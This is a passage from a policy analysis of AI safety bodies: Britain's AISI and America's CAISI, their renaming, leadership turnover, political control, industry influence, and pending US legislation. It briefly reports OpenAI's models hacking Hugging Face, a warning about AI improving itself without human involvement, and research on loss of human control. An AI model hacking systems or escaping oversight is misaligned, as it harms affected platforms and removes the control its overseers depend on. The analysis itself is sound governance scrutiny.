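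Accounts differ on why the order failed. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it lacked enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributed the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both could be true, because the two men's opposition may have persuaded officials. If it did, part of the industry successfully lobbied against the federal oversight that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted.

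The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify auditors. It has no announced enforcement powers. According to 李, the working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. A purely voluntary body largely avoids Cato's constitutional problem, but only because it cannot compel anyone.

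Its timing is also awkward, because the White House accord requires six companies to hire safety auditors by 31 December 2026, quite possibly before the authority that would certify them exists.

Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first group the authority assesses, although they could come under its standards later. Some people feared that the authority would make it harder for competitors to enter the market, especially those with open models. Evidence for this worry, which is Stigler's, would be standards that impose costs on small developers but do little for safety, such as rules that only a large legal department could follow. An expensive test for dangerous abilities would be easier to justify if smaller developers could get help paying for it.

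### Applying the tests to AI bodies

The same three problems are present to different degrees in the bodies that governments already have.

| Body | Growth in its mandate | Dependence on industry | Evidence that lobbying changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Little, though it now sits beside a taskforce for growth | High for access and experienced staff | None known |
| CAISI | Some, through the Commerce Department | High for access and experienced staff | None known |
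| European AI Office | Yes, alongside enforcement | Lower for access, since it has legal powers, but it has few staff to check the answers | Allegations about the code of practice |
| South Korea's science ministry | Yes, by law | Unclear | None known |
| The White House | Yes | High | Good evidence for the June order |

AISI is the clearest case of dependence without evidence of capture. It relies on companies for access and experienced staff, but has still published findings they would have preferred to avoid. No company is known to have persuaded it to soften a finding, but this is only weak evidence that none has, because such a conversation would probably be private.

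At CAISI, political control is easier to document than industry capture. White House officials stopped it from publishing. The administration replaced Collin Burns as its head because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. That decision looks more like hostility to one company than a precaution against industry influence, since Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, kept a role there.

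Such a rule would better suit Christiano's position. 李 describes him as an adviser to CAISI and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, and lists him among the possible scientific advisers to the new industry authority, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. He is among the best-qualified people for all these roles, and nothing suggests that he has favoured OpenAI. But an official who advises on tests of a company's models while sitting on the board of its foundation should at least stay out of decisions about that company.

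The European Commission's broad responsibilities are enough to explain commissioners' caution about heavier regulation, even without lobbying. Campaign groups did allege in 2025 that large developers had used privileged access to weaken the code of practice for general-purpose models. To prove this, researchers would need to show not only that companies had access to the drafting process, but that particular passages became weaker after companies objected and that the companies' arguments were poor.

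South Korea's decision not to impose fines for at least a year suits its AI companies, but governments often introduce new duties gradually. The ministry's enforcement after that period will be better evidence of whether its duty to build up the industry affects how it regulates. If it finds serious violations and keeps issuing warnings instead of even its small fines, it will be reasonable to suspect that this duty is the reason.

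Concern for growth could also explain British ministers' reluctance to pass a frontier AI law, without any capture by AI companies. Reynolds, the business secretary, is responsible for growth, though companies may have encouraged his fear of losing their best models. The government's published lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations usually describe the purpose in only a few words. To find out whether the companies changed Reynolds's mind, researchers would need to know what he thought before the meetings and what the companies told him.

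## Renaming, moving and abolishing AI bodies

Andy Burnham became British prime minister in the week of 20 July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). By 22 July he had abolished the technology department, which housed AISI, and moved the institute to the centre of government.

A British prime minister can move work between departments without asking Parliament, although the government may need a legal order to transfer a duty that an act gives to a particular minister. No act gives AISI any duties, so Burnham only had to move its people, money and contracts. CAISI is just as easy to change. The Commerce Department created it inside NIST, so the commerce secretary could rename it with an announcement.

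### What a move costs

Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, warned in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that restructuring departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Some of that pays for new computer systems and for bringing the salaries of merged staff into line. The rest is the less visible cost of work left undone while staff settle into a new department. Even £200 million, the low end of that estimate, would fund AISI for three years.

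Moving one institute must cost far less than breaking up a department. But if the move took two weeks from each of AISI's 100 or so technical staff, AISI would still lose about four person-years of specialist work.

Moving a body also disrupts arrangements that outsiders seldom notice. AISI could hire quickly because the civil service regulator had let the technology department fill some posts without open competition. That department no longer exists, so the Cabinet Office presumably had to take over the permission or ask for its own. AISI's former colleagues now work in several departments.

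Reorganising a body can also make it less clear who is responsible. When de Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's directors, published their warning to the prime minister on 30 November, the foot of the web page still described AISI as part of the technology department. An outdated web page does little harm by itself, but a company that finds a dangerous flaw needs to know where to report it.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

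AISI had already been renamed once. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reproduces the announcement, in which Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change".

Kyle did change some of the institute's work. It got a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter ten days later to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with those subjects through other programmes. He thought the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing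 models from anywhere, open or closed.

Near the end of his letter, Kyle wrote that models might themselves become a danger without anyone misusing them, so he did not use "security" to mean only protection from criminals and hostile states.

The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. AI Now, an American research group, saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI. It considers those uses risky because the models have security weaknesses. But the announcement described the partnership as a way to assess risks, and testers who look at military uses might well find those weaknesses.

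The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The government and the company would explore how Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could improve public services and help scientists. Sovereign AI, a separate unit, handled the agreement, and Anthropic's chief executive said the company would keep working with the institute on evaluations. Even so, one department was seeking a partnership with a developer while testing its models, and was willing to announce both together. There is no sign that the deal softened the institute's findings.

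### The end of the technology department

Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023, and Burnham closed it just over three years later. Science and innovation went to the business department. Digital government, telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the centre of government, where the new AI Taskforce is also based.

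In *Machinery of Government changes*, the government argued that technology and innovation are the foundation of all industry, culture and public services rather than separate sectors, so the work belongs in the departments where it can have the most direct effect. For AI, it chose a central unit. The Cabinet Office said the Taskforce would learn from the Covid Vaccines Taskforce, which had shown what an empowered unit could do if it answered clearly to the prime minister.

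The comparison is only partly convincing. The Vaccines Taskforce had a measurable goal, which was to get enough doses. The AI Taskforce has to increase growth, improve public services and direct all AI strategy. The government also wound up the vaccines unit after about two and a half years, so it is a better model for speed than for durability.

Dunlop thinks breaking up DSIT was a mistake. The department had struggled for influence at first, and taking on digital government had caused problems with senior recruitment, but by 2026 it had got through the disruption of being set up. It could also consider AI alongside other technologies, infrastructure and the government's digital services. Narayan, the AI minister, works in two departments, and neither has the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's own AI incubator. Dunlop also doubts that moving AI to the centre will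 speed up its use in government, because the Digital Service struggled to modernise government when it was in the Cabinet Office.

Both sides argue mostly about growth and public services. The move may have done some good for safety, because the Cabinet Office has long housed the government's national security staff, who can use AISI's findings on cyberattacks and weapons. But the people who test models now work in a different department from those who make online safety policy, even though both groups have to deal with problems such as chatbots that encourage self-harm.

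AISI does not seem to have lost funding. The Prime Minister's Office said the Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but it did not give AISI's share.

The institute lost much of Jade Leung's time at the end of September, when she gave up her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and became security adviser to the Taskforce. The Cabinet Office attributed the change to her personal circumstances, so it would be unfair to blame the move for it.

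### Answering to the prime minister and to Parliament

The best evidence for putting AISI at the centre of government is how quickly its warning reached the prime minister. In a letter to Burnham dated Sunday 29 November, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that developers were increasingly using AI to build their next models. The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", they wrote, according to The Straits Times. On Monday, Burnham read their main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees. His office published the four-page letter that afternoon and his two-page follow-up to the MPs, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), that evening.

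But AISI had direct access to the prime minister before the move. Leung was both his adviser and AISI's chief technology officer while the institute was still part of the technology department. Burnham also chose to make the letter public. A prime minister who found it embarrassing could have kept it private, and no law requires AISI to send Parliament its own report.

MPs had more trouble reaching the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had asked in July to meet AISI but had received no confirmation until that week. AISI then proposed a date during the party conferences, when MPs would be away. The committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament"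 and asked for a reply by 15 September.

AISI had some excuse, because it changed departments that month and was dealing with the Mythos 5 accident, but both were also good reasons for MPs to want to question it. The reorganisation may also have made scrutiny harder, because most Commons committees are organised by department. Byrne's committee covers the business department and Onwurah's was set up to cover the technology department, but AISI is now in the Cabinet Office.

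AISI's staff are civil servants, who by convention give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers. Byrne therefore copied his letter to Narayan, who could tell the institute to offer a better date. An act of Parliament could deal with this more reliably by requiring AISI to publish an annual report and to appear when a committee asks.

### Three heads in four months

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as an end to using national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for dangerous abilities, and would also examine foreign models and defend American companies against foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome.

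Two heads of CAISI left between April and July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, in April after four days in the post. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that his departure left the centre without a permanent head. *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* (Morris) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason for his resignation but expected to name a successor within weeks.

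In the meantime, Arvind Raman became acting director while also running NIST. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation to that job about two weeks earlier, on 6 July. He had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University.

Fall's three months as director included the export directive against Anthropic's models and the order that stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Either might have made him want to leave, but nobody has shown that they were his reasons.

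Frequent changes of head can be a sign of weak independence, as they are for central banks in developing countries. CAISI had three heads between April and July, so its independence looks weak by that measure. AISI has changed leaders too. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025, and de Zoete was in charge a year later. But there is no sign that British ministers forced anyone out because of a previous employer.

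A government can also take work away from a body without changing its name, budget or staff. In the summer of 2026 the White House introduced "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse that looks for security flaws, coordinates reviews and manages access to some advanced models. Much of that sounds like CAISI's job, but Morris notes that CAISI was not listed among the participating agencies. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department had removed details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

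### What changed in the work

The institutes' tests mostly stayed the same after the two were renamed in the first half of 2025, which suggests that the new names did not matter much. In late 2024, under their old names, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for biological, cyber and software abilities. In 2025, under their new names, both worked with OpenAI on the security of its products. In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

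AISI's research did not become noticeably narrower either. Its December 2026 work on monitoring concerns the loss of human control, one of the institute's original subjects. The institute has also featured on its website its large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people, a subject that fits the word "safety" at least as well as "security". The clearest loss is the work on bias, which Kyle's instructions ended. In early 2024 the institute had drawn attention to racial bias in image generators.

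| Date | Change | Visible effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AISI's new name | New team on crime, no more work on bias, main tests continued |
| June 2025 | CAISI's new name | More attention to foreign models, main tests continued |
| April 2026 | Removal of Burns | No clear effect on testing, but a likely deterrent to recruits |
| June 2026 | Order to CAISI to stop publishing | No more public assessments |
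| July 2026 | AISI's move to the centre | No clear effect on testing |
| July 2026 | Fall's resignation | No clear effect on testing |

CAISI kept publishing for a year after Lutnick renamed it. The order to stop affected its work more than the new name had. Officials could give that order without reorganising anything, so someone tracking only new names and departments would have missed it.

These comparisons are rough because both institutes would have changed their tests anyway as models improved, and because a test that an institute dropped without announcing it would not show up in public records.

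### The American bills

The US House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law under its third name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would stay in NIST and test American and foreign models, relying on voluntary agreements with developers. It would have no power to make or enforce rules.

The bill would protect CAISI's place in government decisions. The White House would have to include CAISI's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would have helped in the summer of 2026, when officials made several decisions about frontier models with little input from CAISI.

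The bill's protection for publishing is weaker. The director could publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so officials could no longer simply order the director not to publish. But they could still replace the director, because the commerce secretary would make the appointment and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. It would not have kept Burns in the post.

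Developers would get stronger protection than the director would. CAISI could not publish a company's information without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This should make companies more willing to share their models. But if CAISI found a dangerous flaw through access that a developer had given it, officials might be unable to use the finding to keep the model off the market.

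The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The centre could pay up to 15 specialists as much as the vice president earns. All these provisions would expire five years after the bill became law.

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed amendments to raise the funding to $100 million and remove the limit on specialists. He withdrew both, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly what the centre needed. The bill will lapse unless the full House and the Senate pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

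Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would put existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

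According to Transformer, the draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and let it license private organisations to audit models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft might protect CAISI better than the smaller bill, because companies would depend on its licensing system and would complain if a president tried to close the centre.

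The clause on state laws left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so its sponsors tried to pass it in pieces. One piece, the FRONTIER Act, would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for committee action in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

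Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote growth. The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study moving CAISI, and only to another part of the Commerce Department.

### A law for AISI

Britain has no comparable bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that planned AI legislation would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have put some distance between it and ministers, but the government never introduced the legislation. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for Labour's promised regulation is much stronger than it was in 2024. The case then rested largely on what AI might one day do, but Anthropic's Mythos has since found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

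Burnham and his business secretary object to a British law that would bind developers before other countries agree to one. A short act could avoid that objection by giving AISI duties, a right to publish and a head whom ministers could not easily dismiss, while requiring nothing of companies. It would give developers little reason to keep their models out of Britain, though they could still withhold early access if they disliked what AISI published.

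The best argument against such an act is that British ministers have often used their freedom well. Kyle added crime and open models to the institute's work without waiting for Parliament. In November 2026 Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and his office said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, and say this would take a political decision to widen its remit. If a detailed statute had fixed that remit, widening it might take an amendment and a year's wait.

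Ministers can use the same freedom to divert the institute from its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI should not lead the use of AI in public services, because taking on too much could overstretch its specialists. AISI now sits beside a Taskforce that has this job, and no law stops a minister from borrowing AISI's engineers for it.

A law can leave technical questions open. The American bill would give CAISI's director 180 days to define which models count as frontier systems, and the director could update the definition later. A British act could similarly leave the research programme open and fix only the matters in which governments are most tempted to interfere, such as what the institute publishes and the grounds for dismissing its head.

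Even a statute gives limited protection. Congress wrote the foreign-aid agency USAID into law in 1998, and the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025 although Congress had not repealed that law. A British government could also leave a statutory AISI in place and cut its budget. But ministers would need Parliament's approval to abolish it, which would give MPs time to object.
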